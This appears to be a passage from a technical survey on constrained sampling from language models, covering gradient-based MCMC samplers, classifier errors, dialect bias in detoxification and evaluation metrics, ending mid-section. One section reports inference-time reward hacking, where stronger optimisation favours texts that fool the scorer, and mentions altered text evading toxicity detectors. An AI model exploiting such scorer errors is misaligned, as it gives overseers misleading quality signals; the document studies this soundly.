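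The proof depends on the factor ½ in the proposal. For a quadratic energy, the error in the gradient's estimate of the energy change is the same for a move and its reverse, so it cancels when the two are compared, leaving only the proposal's normaliser. If N(x) is the sum of the unnormalised proposal weights over all candidates from x, including x itself with weight 1, the uncorrected chain settles on a distribution proportional to N(x) · σ(x). The error in this distribution comes from normalising separately at each step, as in token-by-token steering.

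As α shrinks, the penalty suppresses every candidate except the current text. N(x) tends to 1 everywhere and the error vanishes, but the chain also almost stops moving. The table shows this for the one-token example, where the correct share is 0.731. The last column gives how many steps the chain needs to get within 0.01 of its own limit from either starting point.

| Step size α | Share of +1 in the limit, uncorrected | Steps needed |
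|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.650 | 3 |
| 1 | 0.674 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 0.706 | 15 |
| 0.2 | 0.730 | 283 |
| 0.1 | 0.731 | about 42,000 |
| 0.05 | 0.731 | about 920 million |

Du and colleagues proved that this happens for every log-quadratic target. The number of steps needed to come within ε of the limit is at least

(C · exp(d / 2α) − 1) · log(1 / 2ε)

where d is the smallest distance between two different texts, measured as in the penalty, and C is a constant that depends on the target. The chance of leaving a text shrinks exponentially in 1/α, so the waiting time grows exponentially. In this example a step size of 0.2 would be a fair compromise. For a long text in a large vocabulary, nobody knows in advance where a good compromise lies, or whether there is one.

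A language model's energy is not quadratic, so shrinking the steps does not guarantee that the sampler approaches the right distribution. For example, the energy 0.25x − 0.25x³ has the same slopes at both tokens as the energy in the one-token example, but its target is an even split. The uncorrected sampler would make the same moves in both cases, so it would approach 0.731 instead of 0.5. The acceptance test prevents this because it uses the energies themselves. With α = 1, it would accept every downward move but only 48% of the upward ones, which gives the even split.

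### Changing one position at a time

Gibbs sampling, a classic alternative, picks one position and redraws its token from the exact distribution given all the other tokens. With a left-to-right language model, each change requires computing the energy of the whole text once for every token in the vocabulary, or about 50,000 times. Du and colleagues use the gradient to estimate these energies, draw one token from the estimated distribution, and compute the true energy of only that candidate for the acceptance test.

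They call this Gibbs with Langevin. Its proposal resembles p-NCG's, but without the factor ½ and with a distance penalty twice as strong. It also excludes the current token, since proposing no change wastes a step. In the one-token example, this leaves only one candidate. The test always accepts a move to the more probable token and accepts a move to the less probable one 37% of the time, which again gives the more probable token a probability of 0.731. The distance penalty is essential here too. A similar earlier method without it had almost all its proposals rejected on GPT-2.

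p-NCG suits the start of a run, and Gibbs with Langevin suits the later stage. Starting from random tokens, p-NCG changes many positions at once, and its proposals are still accepted reasonably often. Once a sentence has formed, it proposes at most one change at a time, and about 15% of its proposals change nothing. The hybrid sampler therefore starts with p-NCG and switches to Gibbs with Langevin, choosing positions in random order. Both kinds of step leave the target distribution unchanged.

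### The restaurant reviews

Amini et al. and Du et al. tested their samplers on the same task. A small GPT-2 model fine-tuned on restaurant reviews wrote the opening of a review for one of seven kinds of food, such as Italian, Japanese or fast food. One classifier supplied the constraint, and another checked whether the text was about the right food. In the table, SVS-Langevin uses the SVS density without reflection and refraction. Perplexities are low because the reviews follow a few set patterns.

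| Method | Success | Perplexity | Distinct-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, unsteered | 0.12 | 5.10 | 0.67 |
| FUDGE | 0.30 | 5.59 | 0.65 |
| MuCoLa | 0.58 | 33.09 | 0.51 |
| SVS-Langevin | 0.91 | 14.26 | 0.51 |
| SVS | 0.92 | 13.9 | 0.49 |
| p-NCG | 0.96 | 6.82 | 0.78 |
| Hybrid | 0.99 | 5.17 | 0.68 |

The hybrid sampler produced the requested food almost every time, with text about as predictable as the unsteered model's. This is consistent with σ, since asking for an Italian restaurant should not make the text much less predictable. MuCoLa's results are harder to reconcile with a faithful sampler, although its average perplexity is misleading because French and Japanese reviews averaged 88 and 83, while the other five kinds ranged from 5 to 18.

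SVS and SVS-Langevin scored almost the same, so on this task the gain over MuCoLa came mainly from the different density, and SVS's careful treatment of borders added little. SVS was also slower, taking 84 seconds per batch compared with 31 for SVS-Langevin, 30 for MuCoLa and 10 for FUDGE.

These figures come from 20 texts per kind of food, or 140 in all (Amini and colleagues give the total as 120). The difference between 0.92 and 0.99 is therefore about ten texts. The two papers are not independent replications either, because every row that they share is identical to the last digit. The comparison between old and new samplers depends on whether the conditions really were the same, and the descriptions disagree:

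| Setting | Amini and colleagues | Du and colleagues, 2023 | Du and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens per text | 20 | 20 | 15 |
| Classifier weight, MuCoLa | 2.0 | 2.0 | 25 |
| Classifier weight, SVS | 1.5 | 1.5 | 25 |
| Classifier weight, p-NCG and hybrid | – | 1.25 | 25 |

None of the results for this task changed between the two versions of Du and colleagues' paper. The weight is the power to which the target raises the classifier's probability. Compared with the base model, a weight of 1.25 raises the odds of a text with a classifier score of 0.99 over one with 0.90 by a factor of 1.13, while a weight of 25 raises them by a factor of 11. If the 2023 settings are correct, each sampler had a different target, although the new samplers then succeeded more often with a lower classifier weight. If the 2024 settings are correct, exact samples from the target would also have a success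 rate near 1. Du and colleagues also chose the step sizes that gave the highest success rate, which doesn't measure closeness to σ.

Rejection sampling would have made an exact comparison with σ feasible. The unsteered model wrote about the requested food 12% of the time, so with a weight of 1, rejection sampling would have needed roughly eight drafts per accepted text if the steering classifier agreed with the judge. A few thousand accepted texts would have shown σ's success rate, perplexity and mix of phrases.

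FUDGE looks much weaker here than in Yang and Klein's own experiments, where judges found 74% of its texts on topic. On positive sentiment, Amini and colleagues measured a success rate of 0.57 for FUDGE and 0.55 for unsteered GPT-2, so FUDGE had no visible effect. But Kumar and colleagues had found that it raised the share of positive texts from 61% to 79%. The classifier in the newer tests, a small recurrent network with its own embeddings, may have been poor at judging openings. Length may also have mattered, because a prefix classifier learns to predict the label of a complete review, which might not mention the food until after the twentieth token. So the score of 0.30 is weak evidence about token-by-token steering in general.

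### Sentiment and fixed words

The 2024 version added two tasks with GPT2-Large. On sentiment, the hybrid sampler succeeded in 96% of cases with a perplexity of 23.6, close to the unsteered model's 21.3. SVS succeeded in 84% with a perplexity of 32.7, and MuCoLa in 66% with a perplexity of 85.7. The older methods' results again match those of Amini and colleagues, who describe a task with positive sentiment only. Du and colleagues asked for 60 positive and 60 negative texts, so it is unclear whether all the methods did the same task.

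The other task is simpler because it uses no classifier. Three words had to appear at fixed positions, for instance "shown", "could" and "far" as the fourth, seventh and tenth tokens. Every sampler kept these tokens fixed and changed only the rest, so all of them met the constraint. The task tested whether they could build a natural sentence around the words. Du and colleagues took 43 sets of words from sentences in old books and drew four texts for each set.

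| Source of the texts | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Original sentences | 57.4 |
| MuCoLa | 95.4 |
| SVS-Langevin | 79.1 |
| SVS | 77.2 |
| p-NCG | 71.5 |
| Hybrid | 55.1 |

The methods rank in the same order as before, and the older samplers' results here are new. The original sentences are only a rough reference, since they reflect nineteenth-century and other book prose rather than GPT-2's distribution. The gaps between neighbouring methods are also smaller than the reported spreads, which range from about 10 to 24 points. The clearest result is the gap between MuCoLa and the hybrid. Whole-text samplers have an advantage on this task because left-to-right methods have to plan for a word several tokens ahead.

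These samplers need a lot of computation. Du and colleagues report running them for 4,000 steps per text on the restaurant task and 10,000 on the other two, and each step needs gradients through the base model. The number of tokens stays fixed during sampling.

### Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing

Pynadath and Zhang also use gradients to draw real tokens, but they leave the writing to the base model. Their method, Discrete Auto-regressive Biasing (DAB), works with two sequences: the response Y and an equally long bias sequence B, which acts as a guide. The joint distribution is

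P(Y, B) ∝ p(Y | B) · exp(f(B))

where f is high when B satisfies the constraint, and p(Y | B) is the base model with a bias towards tokens similar to those in B. The guide may be clumsy as long as it satisfies the constraint, because the base model turns it into fluent text. The algorithm starts with an ordinary response and repeats two steps:

1. It copies the response into B and redraws every token of B at once, using the gradient of f. The proposal is a close relative of p-NCG.
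2. It writes a new response from left to right. At each position it lowers the logits of tokens whose embeddings are far from the guide's token, then takes the token with the highest remaining logit.

At the end, it returns the response that best satisfies the constraint.

DAB does not sample from σ, and even its theoretical target is different. The constraint applies to the guide and affects the response only through the bias. Suppose a text has one token, the base model chooses the first of two options 90% of the time, and the constraint also favours that option by 9 to 1. Multiplying the two preferences, as σ does, gives the first option a probability of 98.8%. Under DAB's joint distribution, a bias of zero leaves the probability at the base model's 90%. An overwhelming bias makes the response copy the guide, which also chooses the first option 90% of the time. No bias strength in between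 raises the probability above about 94.5%.

The algorithm does not sample exactly from its own joint distribution either. It makes a single uncorrected move for B and relies on starting from Y to keep the guide compatible with the base model. It also picks the most likely token where the formula specifies a random draw, and selecting the best response at the end shifts the distribution again.

DAB did well at finding good texts. Its main rival in Pynadath and Zhang's tests was BOLT, which adds continuous biases to the logits. On positive sentiment, two external classifiers gave DAB's texts average probabilities of 0.89 and 0.98, against 0.75 and 0.88 for BOLT, though BOLT had the lower perplexity, 9.9 against 11.8. On toxicity, the worst continuation of each prompt scored 0.211 on average for DAB and 0.264 for BOLT, although both produced a toxic text for 6.8% of prompts. DAB was also more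 than twice as fast, at 23 tokens per second against 9.5, because it does not have to backpropagate through the whole generation process. The experiments did not include p-NCG or SVS, so they do not show whether a faithful sampler would have done better.

### Proposals from a language model

Gradients are one source of good proposals. Mireshghallah, Goyal and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2022), in *Mix and Match*, took theirs from BERT, a model trained to fill in missing words from the context on both sides. At each step, the sampler hides one token of the current text and lets BERT suggest a replacement. It accepts the new text x′ in place of x with probability

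min(1, exp(U(x) − U(x′)) · b(old token) / b(new token))

where b is BERT's probability for a token in that position. Both probabilities are available from the same calculation, so the test is cheap and exact. Dividing by b(new token) prevents words that BERT suggests often from appearing too often in the samples.

Since the sampler never differentiates the energy, any program that returns a score can contribute to it. Mireshghallah and colleagues combined sentiment and formality classifiers, a count of changed words and a measure of similarity in meaning. Unlike MuCoLa's models, these did not need to share an embedding table. Their energy also uses BERT to score fluency, so the limiting distribution is not a left-to-right model reweighted by an attribute. Comparing its proportions with those of FUDGE's target would therefore make little sense.

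They ran each chain for 8 to 15 passes over the text, or 160 to 300 proposals for 20 free positions. Because each proposal changes only one word, a chain may have to pass through a bad phrasing to get from one good phrasing to another. Du and colleagues consider gradients unnecessary when a model such as BERT supplies the proposals, but valuable for left-to-right models, which have no equally obvious way to suggest a word in the middle of a text.

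### Regenerating part of the text

A left-to-right model does have a natural proposal for the end of a text. The sampler picks a cut point at random, keeps everything before it and lets the base model write the rest again. Let s be the part that stays, x the old text and y the new one. The Metropolis–Hastings ratio is

[p(y)φ(y) · p(x | s)] / [p(x)φ(x) · p(y | s)] = φ(y) / φ(x)

All the base model's probabilities cancel because both texts start with s. For a yes-or-no attribute and a chain that starts from a passing text, the rule is to keep the new version if it passes and the old one otherwise.

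In the two-token example, where texts must end in g, suppose the sampler rewrites the whole text half of the time and only the second token otherwise. At each step, a text that starts with A becomes one that starts with B with probability 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225. The reverse change has probability 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.025. In the long run, 0.025/(0.025 + 0.225) = 10% of the texts start with A, the same share as under σ.

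This cancellation can fail in two cases. If texts vary in length and the sampler picks a cut uniformly among the positions of the current text, the ratio needs an extra factor to account for the two lengths. If the sampler picks some positions more often than others, such as those where the model was uncertain, the rule has to include the probability of picking the same cut from each of the two texts.

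Another way to repair FUDGE is to have a steered model generate the new ending. The acceptance ratio is then the new ending's importance weight divided by the old one's. With the faulty classifier that scored A at 0.3, the weights were 0.2 for texts that start with A and 0.6 for those that start with B, and 25% of proposals started with A. If every step rewrites the whole text, a move from B to A is accepted a third of the time, and a move from A to B always is. The chance of changing at each step is therefore 0.25/3 = 0.083 from B to A and 0.75 from A to B, which again gives A a 10% share. Running this chain longer reduces the bias, while independent runs of FUDGE would leave A at 25%.

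*Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, by Gonzalez and colleagues, applies this principle to grammars. The sampler regenerates part of a valid text under the grammar's restrictions, so every intermediate text is valid. It then applies the test, and the proportions get closer to the correct ones as the chain runs. Karan and Du's sampler for the power distribution also rewrites endings. If the base model proposes them, the ratio for that target is the new ending's probability divided by the old one's, all raised to the power α − 1. With α = 4, an ending ten times less likely than the old one passes about once in a thousand attempts.

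Regeneration needs no gradients and allows the length to change, but it is poor at revising the beginning of a text. To change the first word, the base model has to rewrite the whole text, and for a yes-or-no attribute the new text is accepted with probability Z, as in rejection sampling. If one text in 435 has the attribute, changing the opening would take hundreds of complete rewrites on average. A gradient-based sampler can replace the first word and keep the rest. One chain can use both kinds of move, provided that each has its own acceptance test. Du and colleagues suggest extending their samplers with insertions, deletions and complete rewrites by a prompted language model.

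## When the classifier misjudges text

Acceptance tests and importance weights bring a method's samples closer to the target distribution σ. But σ depends on the classifier, because the potential φ(x) is usually the classifier's score for the text x. If the classifier misjudges a text, σ gives that text the wrong probability, and even a perfect sampler reproduces the error.

Zheng, Shi and colleagues (2023) formalize the problem in *An Invariant Learning Characterization of Controlled Text Generation*. Let c*(x) be the true probability that the text x has the attribute, and c(x) the classifier's estimate of it. The user wants samples from a distribution σ* proportional to p(x)c*(x). The sampler has access only to c(x), so its target σ is proportional to p(x)c(x). A method's output can differ from σ* because the method samples σ inaccurately or because σ itself differs from σ*, and better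 sampling corrects only the first error.

Hand-written rules can have the same problem. The couplet checker that Yang and Klein used rejects more than half of Shakespeare's lines, so an exact sampler for that checker would never produce the rejected lines.

### A good classifier and a rare attribute

Suppose that 1% of a base model's texts have the attribute, and that a classifier accepts 90% of these and 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 texts, 100 have the attribute and the classifier accepts 90 of them. It also accepts 198 of the other 9,900. Rejection sampling keeps all 288 accepted texts, so only 90/288, or about 31%, of its output has the attribute.

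The classifier correctly labels 97.9% of the base model's texts, but the total variation distance between σ and σ* is 0.69. The success rate, as measured by the classifier, is 100%.

The result depends heavily on how common the attribute is:

| Base-model texts with the attribute | Accepted texts with the attribute |
|---|---|
| 50% | 98% |
| 10% | 83% |
| 1% | 31% |
| 0.1% | 4% |

When 1% of texts have the attribute, raising its share of the accepted texts to 90% would require the classifier to accept only 0.1% of the texts without it, instead of 2%. Steering is most useful for rare attributes, but false positives also do the most harm when the attribute is rare.

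### Why steering makes the errors worse

The example assumes that the classifier's error rates stay fixed. This is reasonable in ordinary classification if new texts resemble the training data, but steered text often doesn't resemble it. Many methods also favour the highest-scoring text, which is a separate problem. A scorer can have a large error even on text close to the base model's usual output, as *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out and the 31% example illustrates.

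Zheng and colleagues used an artificial dataset to demonstrate the effect of a shift between training and test data. They trained a classifier on data in which GPT-3 had inserted grammatical mistakes into the toxic comments, then tested it on data in which the harmless comments contained the mistakes. Its accuracy was 6%, far below chance, because it had learned to treat bad grammar as a sign of toxicity. Such a classifier could fail to detect toxic text from a language model that writes grammatically.

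Their more realistic test compared human labels for text written by GPT-3 with the judgments of a BERT classifier trained on CivilComments, a collection of comments from an online news platform. GPT-3 wrote one set of texts by continuing sentences from the web, and the other in response to prompts asking for a controversial or hateful statement by a member of some profession during a heated conversation. The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1, was 0.54 on the first set and 0.16 on the second. F1 also depends on how common toxic text is in each set, so the change in the kind of text may not explain the whole drop. But scores from Perspective API, the commercial toxicity scorer used for many of the published results, also matched human labels less closely on the second set. Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement,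 fell from 0.36 to 0.15.

Strong steering can fail even without new kinds of text. Suppose that 5% of a model's texts are good and score 1, while 0.1% are bad but fool the scorer and score 2. The rest score 0. With a potential of exp(λ × score), exact samples from σ contain these shares:

| Strength λ | Good texts | Texts that fool the scorer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0.1% |
| 2 | 27% | 4% |
| 3 | 43% | 17% |
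| 4 | 41% | 45% |
| 6 | 11% | 89% |

Up to a point, more strength helps. Beyond it, the average score keeps rising while the share of good texts falls.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, prove that for a broad class of methods, including this exponential weighting and best-of-n, the true quality can change direction at most once as the strength increases. They also looked for this change in 12,600 responses that a 1.4-billion-parameter model wrote to each of 800 prompts. They treated a large reward model's scores as the true quality, and scored the responses for selection with much smaller models trained on the large model's preferences. In some runs, the true quality rose and then fell as best-of-n chose among more candidates. They compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who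 most overestimated the value.

A yes-or-no potential limits the effect of the classifier's mistakes, because it can make a text at most 1/Z times as likely as under the base model, or 35 times in the 31% example. Methods that search for low energy have no such limit. Without its projection step, MuCoLa produced mostly garbled low-energy texts. *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* relates this to earlier findings that neural networks are not robust to changes in their input. Following the gradient leads to inputs that the networks score wrongly, so a sampler better at finding low energies would have produced garbled text more reliably.

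Projection rules out vectors that match no token, but the classifier can also misjudge sequences of real tokens. *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation* (2025) reports that toxicity classifiers trained on human writing frequently misclassify toxic text generated by language models, and that deliberately altered text can escape detection.

### Dialects and groups lost in detoxification

When the goal is to avoid toxicity, most of the base model's texts are already non-toxic, so the main danger is that the classifier rejects harmless text. It may do so more often for some groups of people than for others.

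In *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) tested four ways to detoxify GPT-2 Medium, using toxicity labels from Civil Comments: PPLM, GeDi, fine-tuning on non-toxic text, and a filter that returned the least toxic of ten outputs. They measured how well the modified models predicted three kinds of harmless tweets: those in African American English, versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, and those that mention minority identities with words such as "gay" or "Muslim".

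PPLM raised perplexity by a factor of 2.1 on the White-aligned tweets and by a factor of 4.3 on the tweets with identity terms. Xu and colleagues varied GeDi's steering strength ω. Without steering, perplexity was about three times as high on African American English as on White-aligned English. At the greatest strength they tried, it was almost 400 times as high.

They also asked crowdworkers to compare each method's continuations of 50 prompts in each dialect with those of unsteered GPT-2. All the methods reduced toxicity, but their continuations were less relevant, less fluent and worse in style when the prompt was in African American English. On relevance, the crowdworkers preferred GeDi half as often for these prompts as for the White-aligned ones.

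Xu and colleagues trace the bias to the training labels. Annotators who do not know the dialect often mistake it for toxic language, and many toxic comments are about minorities, so a classifier learns to associate both the dialect and mentions of minorities with toxicity. Xu and colleagues expect similar effects when steering for sentiment.

However, a biased classifier alone is unlikely to explain the size of the increases. If a classifier gives a harmless 20-token tweet only a 10% chance of being harmless, exact conditioning lowers the tweet's probability by at most a factor of ten. This raises its perplexity by at most a factor of 10^(1/20), or 1.12, far less than the factor of 4.3 measured for PPLM. The classifier's bias probably determines which texts' perplexity rises most, while much of the increase comes from how PPLM and GeDi steer generation. Xu and colleagues also attribute part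 of the increase to the move from news comments to tweets.

Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, used a 1.4-billion-parameter model to test output filtering, PPLM, and training new models on data stripped of documents with high toxicity scores. They measured coverage of groups and dialects mainly on the models trained on filtered data, so these results concern the classifier's bias more than any steering method. When the training data was unfiltered, the average loss per token (the logarithm of perplexity) was almost the same for Wikipedia sentences about actresses and actors, at 3.414 and 3.412. Filtering the data increased the loss more for actresses than for actors, more for minority ethnic groups than for European Americans, and more for African American English than for White-aligned English.

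Welbl and colleagues warn that a filter on a model's outputs can be severely biased and still barely raise the loss. If the filter keeps each text with probability at least ε, the loss of an n-token text rises by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. Suppose it discards 99 out of 100 texts about actresses. Such texts nearly disappear from the output, but the loss on a 100-token text about an actress rises by no more than 0.046, or about 1%. In the tests by Welbl and colleagues, the output filter raised the loss by similar amounts for all groups (0.09 to 0.13), but this does not prove that it treated the groups equally.

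Neither paper tested FUDGE or MuCoLa. Both methods would be exposed to the same bias if they used a classifier trained on such labels.

### Classifiers and reward models of 2025 and 2026

Recent studies have mostly measured the scorers rather than steered text. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, found that toxic-bert, a widely used toxicity model, gave text in African American English toxicity scores 1.8 times as high on average as text in Standard American English. Its scores for "identity hate" were 8.8 times as high.

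Reward models, which often supply the potential in newer steering methods, have a related problem. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 of them on pairs of responses for which the better one was known. Translating the prompts and responses into African American English lowered accuracy by 4 percentage points on average, and the drop was significant for 12 models. All 17 favoured replies in mainstream English, even when the prompt was in African American English. The translations came from automatic rules, and speakers had rated such text only moderately natural, so the models may partly have penalised awkward wording. On pairs written by people, some models favoured African American English and others mainstream English.

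Large language models now do much of this classification from a prompt. Wang and Song (2026), in *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, tested four, including DeepSeek Flash and Hy4 Preview, on 421 sentence templates, changing only which of seven groups each template named. Each model's accuracies on hateful and harmless sentences averaged above 95%. But Hy4 missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek missed them 4.4 points more often. The models tended to explain such sentences as personal dislike of an individual. A steering method that used Hy4 to avoid hate speech would therefore let through more hatred of women than of other groups.

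For harmless sentences, most differences between groups in false alarms disappeared once the wording was the same, and those that remained came largely from reclaimed slurs. The templates did not vary dialect, so this result does not settle whether dialect affects false alarms. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) concludes that current detoxification techniques can still suppress legitimate dialect and expressions of identity.

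### When the evaluator makes the same mistakes

A second classifier is useful for checking the output only if it makes different mistakes from the first. In the 31% example, consider a second classifier that, like the first, accepts 90% of texts with the attribute and 2% of the rest. If its errors are independent of the first classifier's, it accepts 29.5% of the output, close to the 31% that has the attribute. If it accepts half of the first classifier's false positives, it accepts 62.5% of the output, and an identical copy of the first classifier accepts all of it.

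Classifiers trained on similar data tend to pick up the same accidental cues. The sentiment experiment in *Gradient-Based Constrained Sampling from Language Models* allows a check of this because it used one evaluator trained on film reviews and another trained on Yelp reviews. The table gives the percentage of 20-token texts that each evaluator rated positive.

| Method | Data used for steering | Film-review evaluator | Yelp evaluator |
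|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-Large, unsteered | none | 46.7 | 47.7 |
| MuCoLa, prompt instead of classifier | none | 87.3 | 91.0 |
| FUDGE | film reviews | 67.6 | 63.0 |
| DExperts | film reviews | 91.2 | 83.4 |
| MuCoLa | film reviews | 84.6 | 77.5 |
| MuCoLa | Yelp reviews | 83.0 | 83.6 |

The film-review evaluator gave higher ratings than the Yelp evaluator only when the steering had also used film reviews, and the gap was then 5 to 8 points. Each row is based on about 300 texts, so differences of about a point mean little, but the pattern is what we would expect if the steering and the evaluator made the same errors.

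Models from different developers do not necessarily make independent errors either. Wang and Song found 26 test sentences that all four models misclassified, whereas independent errors would have produced about 2.7. Of the 26, 24 were general abuse, such as "You are human garbage", which the models labelled as hate speech although the benchmark reserves the term for attacks on protected groups.

### Remedies and their limits

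The most common precaution is to evaluate text with a different classifier from the one used for control. Welbl and colleagues filtered with a BERT classifier and evaluated with Perspective API, but both had been trained on online comments. When texts still scored above 0.75 on Perspective API after strong detoxification, human raters judged most of them harmless. Of the texts from the most heavily filtered model that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Reducing the automatic score further might have removed mainly harmless text.

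Wang and Song specified the attribute more carefully by adding the benchmark's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic, to the prompt. The gap for women shrank from 8.3 to 6.7 points for Hy4 and from 4.4 to 2.6 for DeepSeek, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 also missed more hatred of immigrants, because the definition does not mention them.

Invariant training is meant to make the classifier ignore accidental cues. It divides the training data into groups in which these cues differ, then penalises the classifier for performing unevenly across the groups. In Zheng and colleagues' grammar experiment, this raised accuracy from 6% to at most 16%. On GPT-3's texts, it brought no significant improvement when they tuned the penalty using only the training data. When they tuned it on labelled samples of the text they wanted to classify, the best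 version lowered the loss on the invented statements from 1.02 to 0.69, but it did not significantly improve results on the web continuations.

Khalaf and colleagues leave the scorer unchanged but limit how strongly it influences the output. Their algorithm, HedgeTune, finds the strength at which the true reward stops rising. This requires a sample of true rewards, which can come from a model that takes more compute to run, but that model's errors then affect the result.

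Human ratings come closest to the intended attribute, but people also disagree about which texts have it. Welbl and colleagues had at least three people rate each text and found agreement of 0.49, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) reviews experiments by Sap and colleagues in which annotators were less likely to call a tweet offensive once they knew its probable dialect. Annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic.

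Human raters can also find false positives much more easily than texts the classifier wrongly rejects. In the 31% example, rating 200 accepted texts would estimate the share with the attribute with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. To find the wrongly rejected texts, people would have to rate rejected texts, of which only about one in 970 has the attribute.

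## What many samples reveal and common scores miss

In the two-token example, 10% of texts under the target distribution σ start with A, but FUDGE with the faulty classifier starts 25% of its texts with A. This error is easy to miss in a small batch of outputs. The table gives the expected number of texts that start with A, plus or minus one standard deviation.

| Texts drawn | Exact samples from σ | FUDGE with the faulty classifier |
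|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 ± 1.5 | 6.25 ± 2.2 |
| 100 | 10 ± 3.0 | 25 ± 4.3 |
| 1,000 | 100 ± 9.5 | 250 ± 13.7 |

A count of four in 25 texts has a probability of 14% under σ and 12% under FUDGE, so it is almost no evidence either way. With 1,000 texts, the expected counts are more than ten standard deviations apart. About 65 texts are enough to tell a rate of 10% from one of 25% with a 5% risk of error in each direction, but telling 10% from 11% takes about 10,000.

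All this assumes that we know the correct share. If we don't, a larger sample only makes the wrong answer look more certain. If a quarter of the sampled texts start with A, the usual 95% confidence interval runs from about 8% to 42% for 25 texts, which includes the correct 10%, and from about 22% to 28% for 1,000 texts, which doesn't.

Averages over many outputs also contain the error. If texts that start with A have 40 words and the others have 20, the average length is 22 words under σ, but the average over FUDGE's outputs converges to 25. For any quantity between 0 and 1, the long-run average over the outputs differs from the correct one by at most the total variation distance, which is 0.15 here.

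### Estimating how often a behaviour occurs

Researchers sometimes steer a model towards a rare behaviour to estimate how often the unsteered model shows it. The steered model's success rate does not measure that frequency, and neither does a single example. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that finding one failure is different from estimating its probability.

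The average importance weight over the steered texts estimates Z, the rate at which the base model shows the behaviour. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* to estimate the probability of harmful responses. They matched the results of ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000 from 500 samples.

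An estimate that is right on average can still be wrong in nearly every run. Suppose a behaviour has two forms, each making up 0.05% of the base model's texts. The steered model writes the first form half of the time and the second only once in 100,000 texts. About 99% of runs with 1,000 texts contain no example of the second form and give an estimate of about 0.05%, half the true 0.1%. In the remaining 1%, a single text with a weight of 50 raises the estimate to about 5%. The user can't detect the error from a typical run, because all the texts that show the behaviour have the same weight.

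Xun, Johnson and colleagues (2026) observed this pattern in *PosteriorBench*, a benchmark for sampling rare behaviours. They cite a result that the number of texts needed for an accurate estimate is about e^KL(σ‖q) divided by the success rate, where the divergence compares only texts that show the behaviour. With fewer texts, the estimate is likely to be too low. They estimated probabilities with 4,968 different samplers, using 960 texts from each. For the 1,394 samplers that needed fewer than 960 texts by this formula, the median estimate was about 7% too low. Estimates from the others were mostly too low, and the error grew with the number of texts needed.

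### Datasets of steered text

A dataset of steered texts has the same wrong proportions as the method that produced it. In the example, about 2,500 of 10,000 FUDGE texts start with A instead of the correct 1,000, and a model trained on them learns to start with A 25% of the time.

The error also affects test sets. If a filter fails on 20% of texts that start with A and 2% of the rest, its failure rate is 3.8% under σ but 6.5% on FUDGE's outputs.

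When importance weights are available, the builder of the dataset can correct the proportions by keeping each text with a probability proportional to its weight. In the example, texts that start with A have a weight of 0.2 and those that start with B have a weight of 0.6, so the builder keeps a third of the A texts and all of the B texts. That leaves about 833 A texts and 7,500 B texts, which restores the 10% share of A. This correction is not available for MuCoLa, because nobody can calculate the probability that it produces a given text.

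### Success rate

In the two-token example, the rule that only checks whether the attribute is still possible has a success rate of 100%, although its total variation distance from σ is 0.40. The benchmark by Xun and colleagues contains a more extreme case, where the task was to sample only those of a small model's responses to a book review request that contain an em dash. About 2.5% of its responses do. The two divergences compare only the successful texts.

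| Sampler | Success rate | KL(σ‖q) | KL(q‖σ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model fine-tuned on rejection samples | 18% | 0.4 | 0.3 |
| Model fine-tuned on its own samples (GFlowNet) | 95% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| System prompt chosen for its success rate | 99% | 23.0 | 32.9 |

In the last row, the model was prompted to use em dashes as markers around section headings. The published sample follows that template, whereas in the published example from σ the dash joins two parts of a sentence. The reverse divergence is 32.9 nats, so a typical output of this sampler (by geometric mean) is about 10¹⁴ times more likely under the sampler than under σ. The GFlowNet row shows that a sampler can have a high success rate and still match σ well.

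### Perplexity

Samples from a faithful sampler should have the same perplexity as exact samples from σ, though papers often treat lower perplexity as better. For a yes-or-no attribute, p(x) = Z · σ(x) for every text that has the attribute, so the average negative log-probability of exact samples is the entropy of σ plus log(1/Z). If 1% of 20-token texts have the attribute, the second term alone multiplies perplexity by 100^(1/20), or about 1.26. The entropy of σ may be lower than that of the base model, so the correct perplexity can be higher or lower than that of unsteered samples.

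A sampler can match the perplexity of exact samples while producing very different texts. For example, if all texts are equally long, and four fifths of exact samples are ordinary sentences with a perplexity of 20 while the rest are unusual ones with a perplexity of 60, the overall perplexity is 24.9. A sampler also scores 24.9 if half of its texts are repetitive, with a perplexity of 5, and the other half are garbled, with a perplexity of 124.

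### Distinct-n

Distinct-n falls as the number of texts grows, because common phrases recur. Suppose the target is 1,000 equally likely texts of the same length that share no phrases, and a sampler can produce only 100 of them. The table gives distinct-n as a fraction of its highest possible value.

| Texts drawn | Exact samples | Sampler limited to 100 texts |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.63 | 0.10 |

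The sampler misses 90% of the target, yet it looks only slightly less varied in a sample of 25 texts. The gap is obvious in a sample of 1,000. A large sample does not help if the sampler produces every text but in the wrong proportions. If the target contains 1,000 texts, half about food and half about service, a sampler that writes about food 75% of the time scores 0.59 on a sample of 1,000, close to the correct 0.63. Nonsense also gets a high distinct-n score, because random words rarely repeat a phrase.

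### Maximum toxicity

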